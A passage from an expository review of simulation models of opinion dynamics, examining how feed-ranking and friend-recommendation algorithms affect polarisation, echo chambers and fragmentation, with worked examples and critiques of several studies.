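In Sîrbu and colleagues' model, agents meet in pairs. *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2019) instead models a timeline that fits only 20 posts. Each of its 100,000 users holds opinion A or B. An active user posts their opinion to all their friends, then adopts A or B with a probability equal to that opinion's share of the posts in their own timeline. The platform fills the timeline in one of four ways: at random, oldest posts first, newest posts first, or posts that match the user's current opinion first.

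When the two opinions started with equal shares, none of the filters changed the overall split. When opinion A started at 20%, it stayed there under the random, oldest-first and newest-first filters. Under the preference filter, it fell to between 6% and 9% after 500 steps, depending on the network.

Suppose, for example, that 30 posts are waiting, 24 for B and 6 for A. The preference filter fills a B supporter's timeline with 20 posts for B, so that person can't switch. An A supporter's timeline gets all 6 posts for A and 14 for B, which gives that person a 70% chance of switching. If there were 15 posts for each opinion, supporters of both would have a 25% chance of switching. Applying the same rule to everyone therefore favours whichever opinion is already more common, as in the earlier two-opinion example with replaced meetings.

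The structure of the network affected where opinions ended up. Perra and Rocha compared five artificial networks, including some with high clustering, where a person's friends tend to be friends with each other. In clustered networks, like-minded neighbourhoods formed even when the overall split stayed at 50-50. These neighbourhoods also protected the minority opinion, which kept a 9% share in clustered networks but only 6% in a random network where everyone had a similar number of friends. When timelines held only five posts, the random and newest-first filters produced more like-minded neighbourhoods in clustered networks than the preference filter did, so personalisation wasn't always the main cause.

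Perra and Rocha also let the platform replace some posts with posts for A, which they call nudging. Replacing 10% of posts, or two in a timeline of 20, made A the majority within about 100 to 150 steps, even when only 20% of users held it at the start. By step 500 almost everyone held A. The model's assumptions guarantee that A eventually wins, because users copy what they see and posts for A keep arriving, so opinions can only settle once everyone holds A. The simulation shows how quickly this happens, but it probably overstates the speed for real platforms, since its users give the inserted posts as much weight as posts from friends and never grow suspicious of them.

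When the platform replaced only one post in 20, the preference filter slowed the spread of A compared with random or newest-first timelines, especially in clustered networks. Like-minded groups kept people from hearing each other, which also reduced their exposure to the platform's message.

### Copying one friend or following the majority

In *The effect of algorithmic bias and network structure*, Peralta, Neri and colleagues (2021) tested whether the effect of hiding opposing views depends on how many people it takes to change someone's mind. In their model, the platform has a probability b of hiding each friend who holds the opposite opinion. In one version, a person copies a single visible friend. In another, they follow the majority of their visible friends. A third version lies between the two. A noise parameter, Q, sets how often people act against what they see.

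In a population without separate communities, the two rules gave opposite results. With copying and some noise, both opinions kept equal shares if the platform hid nothing. Hiding opposing friends let one opinion take over most of the population, because supporters of the more common opinion saw fewer opponents than the other side did. Peralta and colleagues' equation for this case implies that this pull towards the majority can outweigh the noise only if Q is below 10%, and that the limit is highest when the platform hides two-thirds of opposing friends. If it hides nearly all of them, hardly anyone switches and the majority gains little.

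Under the majority rule, hiding opponents helped both opinions survive. A person whose friends mostly disagree with them would normally switch, but if the platform hides enough of those friends, most of the ones still visible share the person's view, so the person keeps it.

The results changed again when Peralta and colleagues divided the population into two communities with few links between them. When users copied each other's opinions, the communities could settle on different opinions, but only if the bias was strong enough. Under the majority rule, this split occurred even without bias, and very strong bias could make it less likely. The same filter can therefore produce agreement in a well-mixed population and polarisation in a divided one.

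They also ran the copying model on the links between 973 American political blogs from around the 2004 election. A liberal or conservative blog had about 30 links within its own camp and three to the other. With 80% of opposing contacts hidden and noise at 1%, the equations predicted that about 9% of one camp and 92% of the other would hold a given opinion, and the simulations agreed well. Only the network came from the blogs, so the test shows that the equations work on a realistic network but is not evidence that filtering divided the bloggers.

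### Separate rules for posting and distributing

A user decides what to post, and the platform decides who sees it. Ferraz de Arruda, Cardoso and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling how social network algorithms can influence opinion polarization*, give each decision its own rule. Opinions run from −1 to 1. At each step a random user comes across a piece of content and may post it, depending on how far it is from their own view. The algorithm then delivers the post to each friend with a probability that depends on the distance x between the two users' opinions. One version of this rule is:

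probability of delivery = cos²(πx/4 + φ)

The setting φ determines which friends the algorithm favours. With φ = 0, it always delivers a post to a friend who agrees completely with the sender, delivers it half the time to a friend whose opinion is a distance of 1 away, and never delivers it to a friend with the opposite opinion. With φ = 1.47, these probabilities are about 1%, 40% and 99%, so the algorithm favours friends who disagree. The recipient's opinion moves 0.1 towards or away from the post, and is more likely to move away if the post is far from it.

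When users posted everything they came across and kept the same friends, favouring similar friends gave opinions with two peaks, and favouring dissimilar friends gave a single peak. This pattern fits the personalisation-polarisation hypothesis but has a different cause, which is how many posts each user receives. Because users post everything, a post's content is unrelated to its author's opinion, and the model's rules imply that moves towards and away from such content cancel out on average. With opinions evenly spread and φ = 0, a user in the middle gets about 82% of friends' posts and a user at either extreme gets 50%. Users at the extremes therefore change their minds less often, so more of them accumulate there. This calculation correctly predicts which values of φ gave one peak and which gave two in the simulations. The effect would disappear if the platform replaced undelivered posts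 so that everyone received the same number.

What users shared also affected the distribution of opinions. When the algorithm delivered every post, the distribution had one peak if users shared only content close to their own views, and two if they also shared content they strongly opposed.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then allowed rewiring, in which a user whose opinion moves away from a post may drop its author and connect to a random stranger. On random networks, echo chambers, where opinions divide and friends mostly agree, formed only with rewiring. They appeared when users posted everything and φ was close to 1.5. At that value, the algorithm mostly shows users posts from people they disagree with, strongly or moderately depending on the version of the rule. Users then drop friends they disagree with until most of the remaining connections are between people who agree.

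Without rewiring, opinions could still be polarised, but members of each camp had friends in both camps. The exception was a network that began as two almost separate communities, where 23 of 50 runs with identical settings ended in echo chambers and the rest in consensus. The simulations with rewiring produced a two-peaked spread of opinion similar to that in Twitter networks on gun control and abortion. This is weak evidence for the model, since many other processes could produce two peaks.

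### Can showing people more diverse contacts prevent fragmentation?

If favouring similar users can divide a population, a platform might try to favour dissimilar ones. Blex and Yasseri (2020), in *Positive algorithmic bias cannot stop fragmentation in homophilic networks*, argue that this would fail. They imagine an infinite network of people of two fixed types, red and green, who form a new tie at each step and gradually lose old ones. The probability p that a new tie is with someone of the same type depends on the person's current ties:

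p = f(share of ties with the other type)

The function f rises with that share at a decreasing rate and reaches 1 when all of a person's ties are with the other type. Blex and Yasseri conclude that p always approaches 1, so the types separate completely, and that no amount of rewiring towards the other type can prevent this.

The conclusion doesn't follow from their rule. Their proof shows that p changes less and less as ties accumulate, so it settles down, but not that it settles at 1. It can't settle at 1, because as people gain ties with their own type, the share with the other type falls, and so does their preference for their own type. If f is the square root and all ties last equally long, p settles where p = √(1 − p), at about 0.62, so 38% of ties still connect the two types.

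The argument about algorithms has a related problem, because Blex and Yasseri infer fragmentation from p, which describes the ties people try to form rather than the ties they have. They consider the most extreme intervention, in which the platform converts every same-type tie into a tie with the other type. Everyone then tries to connect with their own type, so p equals 1. Blex and Yasseri interpret this as complete fragmentation, even though everyone's actual ties are with the other type.

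A milder intervention would also work in the square-root example. If the platform converted 20% of new same-type ties, the share of ties between the types would rise from 38% to about 46%. People would partly offset the change by seeking out their own type 68% of the time instead of 62%. Users may undo some of a platform's efforts, but the model doesn't show that they undo all of them. It also assumes that nobody changes their mind, so it can't show how diverse contacts would affect opinions.

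### Newer models of opinion-based feeds

In recent models, opinions, networks and feeds change together. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates 500 users who see posts from the accounts they follow and ten recommended posts. Users are influenced only by posts whose opinions are within a certain distance of their own, a rule called bounded confidence. They sometimes unfollow someone whose post is beyond that distance and follow the author of a recommended post instead. The recommender picks posts at random, posts from accounts that share many connections with the user, or posts with the opinions closest to the user's own.

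When users changed their opinions and their contacts at comparable speeds, opinion-based recommendations tended to divide the network before opinions had separated. In populations that eventually agreed, however, these recommendations reduced polarisation along the way. A researcher who looked only at who follows whom would therefore see signs of polarisation, even though opinions might have become less polarised.

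When the network divided first, the population almost always reached consensus if nobody reposted, but often stayed polarised if people did. A repost can show followers an opinion they reject even when they agree with the person who shared it, which can lead them to unfollow that person long after most contacts have settled. In *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, Franco and Couto (2026) found that matching by opinion and matching by shared friends both polarised their simulated population. However, adding a little shared-friend matching to strong opinion matching kept the network connected and favoured moderate opinions.

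*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, August 2026) places users in two layers. One is a physical space where they move around and influence those nearby, and the other is a feed with ten slots for other users' content. Attention is limited, so time spent on the feed reduces the influence of neighbours. Araújo compares a feed that favours similar opinions, a neutral feed that ignores opinion, and a "controversy" feed that favours opinions 0.8 away from the user's own on a scale from −1 to 1.

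With assimilation alone, people who rarely moved around formed about seven opinion groups. Giving 20% to 30% of attention to neutral digital contacts reduced the number to between three and four. A similarity feed preserved the groups and hid them from their members, who saw almost no disagreement in their feeds. These results agree with those of Sîrbu and colleagues.

Araújo then made users move away from opinions at least 0.9 from their own, and the order reversed. With 60% of attention on the feed, the final variance of opinions, which can't exceed 1, was 0.98 with the neutral feed, 0.89 with the controversy feed and 0.66 with the similarity feed. A simplified version with two camps at −0.6 and 0.6 explains the difference. Half the content in the neutral feed comes from the other camp, compared with less than 1% in the similarity feed, so users of the similarity feed rarely see anything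 that repels them.

Here too, matching by similarity mainly slows the change in opinions. According to Araújo's equations, the camps would reach the ends of the scale after about two units of time with the neutral feed and about 850 with the similarity feed. The simulations covered only 80 units. A similarity feed delays agreement when people move towards each other, and delays separation when distant opinions repel them. Araújo fitted none of the model's parameters to data and calls repulsion contested, citing laboratory experiments that found little evidence of it.

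## Why the effect depends on how people influence each other

The relative effects of Araújo's feeds reversed once users began to move away from distant opinions. Mäs and Bischofberger found a similar reversal in 2015. They modelled personalisation as a tendency to meet people with similar opinions, and combined it with each of two influence rules. According to Keijzer and Mäs's summary, personalisation increased polarisation when users exchanged arguments, which can reinforce their views, and reduced it when users moved away from distant opinions.

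Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, said in 2018 that the company needed to stop contributing to filter bubbles, according to IAST's *Should we burst our filter bubbles?*, a 2024 interview with Keijzer. His view fits the argument model. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had argued that showing people an article from the opposite perspective can deepen polarisation, which fits the repulsion model.

### The rules of the two models

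The argument model comes from Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*. Each agent remembers a fixed number of arguments. An argument for a policy counts as 1 and an argument against as −1, and the agent's opinion is the average. At each step the program draws a recipient, i, and then a source, j, with this probability:

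p(j) = sim(i, j)^h / Σ sim(i, k)^h

The similarity, sim, is 1 for identical opinions and 0 for opinions at opposite ends of the scale. The number h sets how strongly the choice favours similar people, and at h = 0 the choice is random. The source passes on one of its arguments, chosen at random. The recipient adopts it and forgets the least recently mentioned argument.

Mäs and Flache started one simulation with 100 agents who all held an opinion of 0, each based on five arguments for and five against, drawn from a pool of 60. Under assimilation or repulsion, their opinions would never change, because the agents already agree. With argument exchange and a very strong preference for similar people (h = 9), opinions spread across the whole scale within about 10,000 meetings. After 30,000 meetings, or 300 per agent, almost all agents were at one end of the scale or the other.

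In Mäs and Flache's repulsion model, agents communicate opinions instead of arguments. An agent's opinion moves away from another's if the two differ by more than half the scale, and towards it otherwise. Repulsion is weaker near the ends of the scale so that opinions can't move past them.

### A like-minded user, then an opponent

Suppose Dana remembers four left-wing arguments and one right-wing argument. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), her opinion is −0.6. She first meets Emil, who is also at −0.6, and then Farah, who is at 0.6. In the repulsion model, she moves towards Emil or away from Farah by a quarter of the distance between them. In the argument model, we assume everything she hears is new to her and each of her five arguments is equally likely to be the oldest.

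| Dana's opinion | Argument model | Repulsion model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| After meeting Emil | −1 (16%), −0.6 (68%) or −0.2 (16%) | −0.6 |
| After then meeting Farah | −0.36 on average | −0.9 |

A feed that hides Farah's posts from Dana removes a moderating influence on her in the argument model, but a polarising one in the repulsion model.

On average, Emil doesn't move Dana at all, even though Mäs and Flache explain polarisation by saying that like-minded people mostly give each other arguments that strengthen their existing leaning. Emil has an 80% chance of offering Dana a left-wing argument, but it makes her more extreme only if it replaces her one right-wing argument, which has a 20% chance of being the oldest. He has a 20% chance of offering a right-wing argument, which then has an 80% chance of replacing a left-wing one and making her less extreme. Dana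 therefore has a 16% chance of moving in each direction.

In this example, polarisation therefore has to come from chance moves that add up. In a strongly personalised feed, few opponents are around to reverse them. People can also get stuck at the ends of the scale. Once Dana has forgotten her last right-wing argument and meets only people who have forgotten theirs, she can't learn another one. Like-minded people reinforce each other more directly when they know the same counter-arguments but different supporting ones, as members of a political party might. Anything new they tell each other then makes them more extreme.

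Besides keeping Dana away from Farah, personalisation can produce consensus in the repulsion model. Keijzer and Mäs point out that the most extreme users will mostly meet people who are similar but slightly less extreme, and who gradually pull them towards the middle. This requires people at every point between the extremes. If a platform introduces personalisation after two camps have formed, there may be nobody left between them to pull them together. That is why the two camps in Araújo's simplified model still moved apart under the similarity feed, though very slowly.

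Personalisation also gives limited protection against polarisation if people are easily repelled by views unlike their own. *Polarization on Social Media* (2024), by Keijzer and co-authors, describes 320 simulation runs with 50 agents, each of whom heard only from a fixed number of the agents closest in opinion. When agents heard from about 80% of the population, lowering the difference in opinion at which repulsion began led to an abrupt switch from consensus to two camps at opposite ends of the opinion scale. When they heard from only a small share, this threshold hardly mattered over most of its range, but two camps still formed if even minor disagreements repelled people.

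Studies of neighbourhood segregation have found the same reversal. *How, when and where can Spatial Segregation Induce Opinion Polarization?* (Feliciani, Flache and Tolsma, 2017) compared the two influence rules in populations with different levels of segregation between groups. In the description published with the model's code, Feliciani (2016) reports that stronger segregation reduced polarisation under repulsion and mildly increased it under argument exchange. The effect of personalisation was also small in *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, which simulated users who update their beliefs rationally, using Bayes' rule. The effect was statistically significant, but this means little because adding runs to a simulation can make almost any difference significant.

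### Individual, local and global assumptions

Keijzer and Mäs argue that predicting the effect of personalisation requires knowing about three levels of a communication system. The individual level covers what people post and how they respond to what they read. This includes whether influence works through reinforcement or repulsion, and whether users exaggerate their views to impress like-minded followers, which would make a debate look more heated than the opinions behind it. The local level covers who sees a post and when, including whether it reaches one person or many at once.

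The global level is the shape of the whole network. Keijzer and Mäs illustrate it with a bounded-confidence model on ring-shaped networks, some of them highly clustered. They use the confidence limit to represent personalisation, assuming that an algorithm hides everything beyond it. Tightening the limit from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the average number of opinion groups from about two to almost six. Clustering raised the number further, and did so most when personalisation was strongest. A platform may itself increase clustering if it suggests the same like-minded stranger to two users who are already friends.

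### Can a small bias tip the system?

Bakshy and colleagues found that Facebook's ranking algorithm separated users from opposing content less than the users' own choices did. Many people found this reassuring. Keijzer and Mäs reply that a small increase in separation can matter a great deal if users are already strongly separated, just as one more degree makes water boil at 99°C but not at 50°C. The increase affects many users at once, and each of them then influences others.

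The argument model by Mäs and Flache allows a direct test of this idea. Mäs and Flache varied h from 0 to 8 in groups of 20 agents, with 500 runs for each value, and counted the runs that ended with two camps at opposite ends of the opinion scale. To show how strong each preference is, the table also gives the share of meetings that would cross the divide between two large, equal camps at −0.6 and 0.6.

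| h | Meetings across the divide | Runs ending in two opposed camps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None |
| 1 | 29% | None |
| 2 | 14% | None |
| 3 | 6% | 1 of 500 |
| 4 to 8 | 2.5% or less | More, rising with h |

In this model, the preference for similar people must pass a high threshold before lasting splits occur. Personalisation could cut contact between the camps from 50% to 14% without causing a single lasting split. Mäs and Flache explain the threshold by how long a split takes to complete. When the preference is weaker, a split takes longer, so there is more time for someone to pick up a counter-argument from the other side and spread it within their own camp. Above the threshold, a slightly stronger preference makes a split more likely but not certain.

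The tipping argument also depends on an influence rule that lets opinions move apart. Dandekar, Goel and Lee proved in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) that repeated averaging never polarises a population, however strongly people prefer similar contacts. Polarisation became possible in their model when people also interpreted mixed evidence as support for what they already believed. Even bounded confidence has a tipping point only at some levels of tolerance. In simulations by Sîrbu and colleagues, a stronger bias only delayed agreement once tolerance was high.

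Biased interpretation can make the threshold much easier to reach. In *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, Banisch and Shamon (2022) use an opinion scale from −4 to 4 and let the chance of accepting an argument depend on the recipient's opinion. At the strength of bias they had estimated from an experiment, someone at 2 accepts a supporting argument 73% of the time and an opposing one 27% of the time. Their companion paper, *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022), adds a rule that people exchange arguments only if their opinions are less than four points apart. The population still reached a moderate consensus without biased interpretation, but a small bias made two opposed camps the most likely outcome. At about twice the estimated strength, a population could stay divided for a long time even when everyone met at random, with no personalisation.

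Occasional contact with the other side works against tipping. Mäs and Flache show that the separate groups in a bounded-confidence model eventually merge if people have even a 1% chance of being influenced by someone whose opinion is beyond their limit. In their own model, a split is permanent only because agents at opposite ends have no chance of meeting. Real users come across opposing arguments at work, on television or in replies to a friend's post, and these would presumably wear down a split in the same way unless people dismissed them.

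If influence works by repulsion, a small increase in personalisation could tip a population towards consensus instead. The warning that a little more personalisation might be dangerous therefore depends on influence working by something like reinforcement.

Keijzer and Mäs note that polarisation in their reinforcement model stayed low for a long time and then rose quickly, so a lack of harm so far doesn't rule out harm later. This tipping argument makes a fair point about the model, but it is hard to refute unless its supporters say how much personalisation would be too much and how long the effect would take. If they gave a threshold, researchers could check whether a real platform is near it. The argument would also look weak if polarisation rose smoothly as platforms added personalisation over many years, or if repeated contact with like-minded people left users no more extreme.

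### The reply that users are not separated enough

Sceptics doubt that users live in bubbles. The media scholar Axel Bruns, whom Keijzer and Mäs quote, concluded in 2019 that the disconnect between users is "too mild to create any deleterious effect". The book chapter *Social Media, Echo Chambers, and Political Polarization* accepts that most political exchanges on social media are between people with similar ideas. But it cites research that found that contact across political lines was more frequent than commonly believed, and that social media exposed people to more diverse news than other media did.

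SNS's *Social Media and Political Polarization* (2020), a brief from a Swedish research institute, makes a similar case using records of Americans' web browsing. It also argues that digital media can hardly explain, on their own, trends in American opinion that go back two decades, because they became much more important after 2013. This is a good reason to doubt that personalisation caused most of the polarisation seen so far. But it is weak evidence about the future, and according to the brief, the political effects of digital media will probably grow.

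The evidence of frequent contact across the divide is a stronger objection to the tipping argument. If reinforcement works as in Mäs and Flache's model, a population in which 15% or 20% of meetings cross the divide will probably not tip into polarisation. The margin of safety is smaller if people interpret arguments in a biased way, and people can see an opponent's post without taking in its argument.

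If contact with opponents pushes people's views further apart (repulsion), however, frequent contact causes polarisation, and mild separation would be harmful because it allows that contact to continue. Bruns's conclusion that weak bubbles are harmless therefore depends on how people influence each other just as much as Pariser's conclusion that strong bubbles are harmful.

### Telling the models apart

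Mäs and Flache tested the models on people by arranging meetings in the same order as Dana's. They had 96 participants, in groups of eight, discuss by computer where to build a leisure centre on a line between two imaginary towns. Each participant received three arguments, two for one town and one for the other. Participants then had three meetings with people who leaned the same way, followed by four with people who leaned the other way. Depending on the condition, partners saw each other's opinions, an argument, or both.

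| Influence rule | Three like-minded partners | Four opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | No change | Groups converge |
| Repulsion | No change | Groups move apart |
| Argument exchange | Groups move apart | Groups converge |

Mäs and Flache concluded that exchanging arguments can polarise people without any repulsion. Their design favoured reinforcement because everyone who leaned towards the same town had the same counter-argument, so the only new argument a like-minded partner could offer was a supporting one. In the model, learning one such argument moves a person's opinion from −0.33 to −0.5. It is unknown whether friends on social media have their counter-arguments in common to this extent.

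The experiment was a weaker test of repulsion. Judging by the arguments they received, opponents started only a third of the scale apart, less than the half at which Mäs and Flache say repulsion begins. Participants also knew nothing about their partners' age, background or politics, so they had little reason to dislike them. Mäs and Flache say the result doesn't rule out repulsion in other settings.

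Earlier studies that seemed to show repulsion often had another explanation. In one, by Mazen and Leventhal, expectant mothers heard a favourable message about breastfeeding. A week later, those who shared the speaker's skin colour had become more positive about breastfeeding and the others more negative. But all the mothers may have been growing more negative that week, with the message reversing the trend only among those who resembled the speaker. The study had no comparison group that heard no message, so we can't tell. Other experiments showed participants the views of both allies and opponents, so a move towards an extreme ally could look like a move away from an opponent.

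To choose between the models, researchers need to measure people's private opinions before and after they see a single post from someone whose opinion is known, and compare the change with that in people who saw no post. The posts should come from people whose views range from very close to the reader's to extremely different, because the models make different predictions at both ends. Researchers also need to know whether the post contained an argument the reader hadn't heard. Most evidence for persuasive arguments comes from face-to-face groups, and Keijzer and Mäs doubt that very short online messages carry arguments in the same way. In the online experiment reported in *Polarization on Social Media*, people mostly moved towards the views they read, with weak signs of repulsion only when the disagreement was very large. If that holds more widely, a feed's effect will depend on how often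 its users encounter people who disagree with them that much.

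## Simulations that match users by age, interests or shared friends

How often users come across people who strongly disagree with them depends partly on what the ranking algorithm matches them by. Most of the simulations so far matched users directly by opinion. Real systems can match them by behaviour, demographics or network without knowing their politics. But people's ages, tastes and friends often correlate with their political opinions, so matching users by these traits can also separate people who disagree.

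### Age as a stand-in for opinion

In this made-up example, half of a population supports a new tax and half opposes it. Half are young and half are old, but 80% of supporters are young and 80% of opponents are old. The algorithm's only data about users is their age. It gives posts from a user's own age group a weight of 1 and other posts a weight of 0.2, and it fills every feed to the same length.

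Because the age groups are the same size, 83% of the posts in each feed come from the user's own age group (1 out of 1.2) and 17% from the other. Opponents write 20% of the posts by young people and 80% of the posts by old people, so they account for 0.83 × 0.2 + 0.17 × 0.8 = 30% of a young supporter's feed and 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2 = 70% of an old supporter's. Four out of five supporters are young, so the average across supporters is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%, compared with 50% without ranking. Opponents likewise see supporters in 38% of their feed on average.

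Users vary widely around this average. Older supporters see more opposing posts than they would without ranking, because most people their age disagree with them.

The next table varies how closely age and opinion go together. Its last column shows what would happen if users saw only posts from their own age group.

| Share of each camp in its main age group | Contacts across opinions, weight 0.2 | Contacts across opinions, own age group only |
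|---|---|---|
| 50% (age and opinion unrelated) | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 49% | 48% |
| 80% | 38% | 32% |
| 90% | 29% | 18% |
| 100% | 17% | 0% |

When age and opinion are unrelated, matching by age has no effect on contact between the camps, even if young and old never see each other's posts. A weak link also has little effect, because age has to predict the opinions of both the recipient and the source. If a is the share of each camp in its main age group and s is the share of posts from the recipient's own age group, then:

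contacts across opinions = ½ − ½ × (2a − 1)² × (2s − 1)

Squaring 2a − 1 makes a small number much smaller. With a = 0.6, for example, it turns 0.2 into 0.04.

Matching on several traits can separate the camps much more than matching on one. If the algorithm also matched users by region, and region were as closely correlated with opinion as age is, contacts across opinions would fall from 38% to 29%. A third such trait would lower them to 23%. This calculation multiplies the weights and assumes that the traits are unrelated to each other within each camp. Real systems record hundreds of choices per user, so they could come close to sorting people by opinion even without data on what those opinions are.

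What happens next depends on the influence rule. If users imitate single posts, the gap between the age groups gradually closes, as in the earlier example with Kozitsin's matrix F, and age predicts opinion less well. If each user instead adopts the majority opinion in their feed, all the young come to support the tax and all the old come to oppose it, because young people's feeds contain 70% support and old people's feeds 70% opposition. The share of contacts between supporters and opponents then falls to 17%.

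### Cultural models with several traits

In 1997 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a model in which people influence each other more if they have more in common. Each agent has several cultural features, such as religion or taste in music, and each feature takes one of a fixed number of values. Neighbours interact at a rate proportional to the number of features on which they match, and each interaction makes them match on one more, as *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited* (2010) explains. If one feature is a political opinion and the rest are interests, the model resembles a feed that matches people by overall similarity.

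In Axelrod's model, neighbours with nothing in common never interact, so differences between them can last. On a 10 × 10 grid of agents, this produces stable boundaries between cultural regions, according to *Cultural commons and cultural evolution* (2010). *Effects of Mass Media action on the Axelrod Model with Social Influence* (2010) reports that the original model predicts diversity in very small societies and a single culture in larger ones. That would suggest a single culture on a platform with millions of users.

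The agents in Axelrod's model communicate in pairs. *Communication in Online Social Networks Fosters Cultural Isolation* (Keijzer, Mäs and Flache, 2018) shows with mathematics and simulation that one-to-many communication preserves more diversity than communication in pairs. It also makes individuals and small groups more likely to end up with nothing in common with their own contacts.

This can happen in a group of four people. Gita likes jazz and tennis, Hugo and Ines like jazz and football, and Jonas likes rock and football. Gita and Jonas are each friends with Hugo and Ines but not with each other. Suppose Jonas posts about rock. Hugo and Ines each share one of their two interests with him, so each has a 50% chance of taking up rock, and there is a 25% chance that both do. If both do, Gita has nothing in common with either friend and the other three agree on everything, so no one's interests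 can change any more. In face-to-face meetings, Jonas could persuade only one of them at a time. Gita might then meet the other before Jonas does and take up football, which would keep her connected to the group.

Feeds also differ from pairwise meetings because a user sees many people's posts together. *Layered social influence promotes multiculturality in the Axelrod model* (2016) describes a variant of the Axelrod model in which agents respond to all their neighbours at once. *Effects of Mass Media action on the Axelrod Model with Social Influence* reports that this change profoundly alters the model's main implications.

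Axelrod's model can't represent polarisation because its features are categories with no distance between them. If the feature is musical taste, for example, rock is no further from jazz than from folk. The finding by Keijzer and colleagues is therefore about fragmentation and isolation.

### Suggestions based on shared friends

In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) simulated the effect of suggesting contacts who share many friends. In the simulations, these suggestions polarised people even though neither the platform nor the users chose contacts by opinion. The suggestions created close-knit groups, which the researchers call inadvertent echo chambers, and different groups could then hold on to different opinions.

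Franco and Couto use the same rule for suggestions and give the full formula. Apart from a little noise, the chance that the platform suggests someone is proportional to the number of shared friends raised to a power, η (eta). With η = 0, suggestions are random. With η = 1, a person with six shared friends is six times as likely to be suggested as a person with one, and with η = 2, 36 times as likely. In their version, the user always accepts the suggestion and drops a random existing contact. Ties to other circles therefore disappear one by one, and most of the replacements come from the user's own circle.

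The influence rule is a form of reinforcement:

new opinion = γ × old opinion + K × average of tanh(α × contact's opinion)

The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so even a very extreme contact has limited influence. Franco and Couto set γ = 0.99, K = 0.1 and α = 0.3, which keeps opinions between −10 and 10. If a user and all their contacts are at 1, the user's next opinion is 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.29 = 1.019, so contact with people who hold the same opinion makes the user slightly more extreme. If half of the contacts were at −1, their influence would cancel out that of the other half, and the user's next opinion would be 0.99.

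Under this rule, two camps that are equally large and equally far from neutral last only if fewer than about 27% of each user's contacts are in the other camp. Above that level, the whole population eventually ends up on one side. In the tax example, two camps last even though 38% of contacts initially crossed the opinion divide. All young people see the same mix of posts, as do all old people, so the young come to share one opinion and the old another. The camps then coincide with the age groups, only 17% of contacts cross between them, and they settle at about 6.4 and −6.4.

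Some people might move away from their opponents' views instead of towards them. Santos and colleagues also simulated networks with both kinds of people, and found that connecting users who had few friends in common moderated opinions. This suggests that a platform need not avoid connecting people who disagree just because it repels some of them, though that presumably depends on how many are repelled. In a summary for the University of Amsterdam, they argue that small changes to how platforms make suggestions could have large effects on polarisation, but that the suggestions have to be useful enough for people to follow them.

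In Franco and Couto's simulations, matching users mainly by opinion produced polarisation at a matching strength of about 1, while matching them mainly by shared friends required a strength above 1. Strong matching by opinion split users into two groups of roughly equal size with no ties between them, while strong matching by shared friends produced one close-knit majority and many small communities that disagreed with it. The standard deviation of opinions was lower with shared-friend matching because most people were on the same side, but the network was in more pieces.

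Matching by shared friends can even connect users from opposing camps. In a network with two equal camps and no other groups, where everyone has many friends and 20% of friendships cross the divide, a friend of a friend is in the other camp with a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. Friends of friends are therefore a more mixed group than a user's existing friends. However, a user has about twice as many friends in common with someone in their own camp as with someone in the other, so a high η favours the user's own camp. The table gives the share of suggestions that cross the divide, according to this simplified calculation.

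| Existing friendships across the divide | Suggestions across it, η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 46% | 42% |
| 20% | 32% | 18% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |

At all three strengths, the suggestions in the weakly divided network are more mixed than the existing friendships, so following them would weaken the division. In the two more divided networks, following them would weaken the division when η = 1 and deepen it when η is 2 or more.

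Cinus and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, also found that the starting network matters. They generated artificial networks, setting how often like-minded people were connected and how separate the communities were. Suggestions strengthened echo chambers only if ties between like-minded people were already more common than other ties. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), this effect disappeared or reversed if the network was already segregated. Under certain assumptions, some algorithms contributed dramatically to polarisation and others only slightly. Cinus and colleagues tested three remedies and found that suggesting people with different opinions might reduce both echo chambers and polarisation.

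Simulations on real networks also give mixed results. In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021) used several well-known recommendation methods to add links to Twitter networks, while simulated users repeatedly averaged their opinions with those of their contacts. The recommendations increased or reduced polarisation, depending on the method. Averaging can't push opinions apart, so the increases may come from the polarisation measure, which combines opinions with network structure.

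The survey also describes simulations in which people were more easily influenced by opinions close to their own. When this bias was strong, polarisation rose with every recommendation method, but by less than it did when the bias acted alone on a fixed population. Polarisation can therefore rise on a platform even while the platform's suggestions are slowing it down.

### Friends of friends who already agree

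In Santos and colleagues' model, suggested contacts don't depend on opinion. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) adds agreement to matching by shared friends. Each of its 100 simulated agents holds one of two opinions and has about four contacts. At each step, a random agent either copies a contact's opinion or replaces a contact with someone who shares the agent's opinion. In one version the new contact can be anyone in the network, and in the other it has to be a friend of a friend.

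They ran each setting 500 times. With frequent rewiring and a free choice of contacts, the network usually split into two groups of nearly equal size, one for each opinion. When new contacts had to be friends of friends, it broke into many small groups. In networks that began with high clustering, the most common group size was only about eight agents. The population was also less likely to end up with a single opinion, because small groups that had become disconnected from the rest could keep their own opinions.

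Many agents lost all their contacts under friend-of-friend rewiring. They couldn't regain any, because an agent without friends has no friends of friends and can't be suggested to anyone else. With free choice, another agent could still pick them at random. When Veider and colleagues weakened the preference for agreement, friend-of-friend rewiring mostly produced isolated agents, though it still left more echo chambers than free choice did.

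The danger is probably smaller on a large platform than these numbers suggest. Someone with four contacts can lose them all quickly, but most Facebook users have far more. Veider and colleagues found fewer echo chambers when agents had more contacts. Their comparison also provides little evidence about suggestions that ignore opinions, because even at its most restrictive, the main version lets agents refuse everyone who disagrees with them.

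### Matching by past choices

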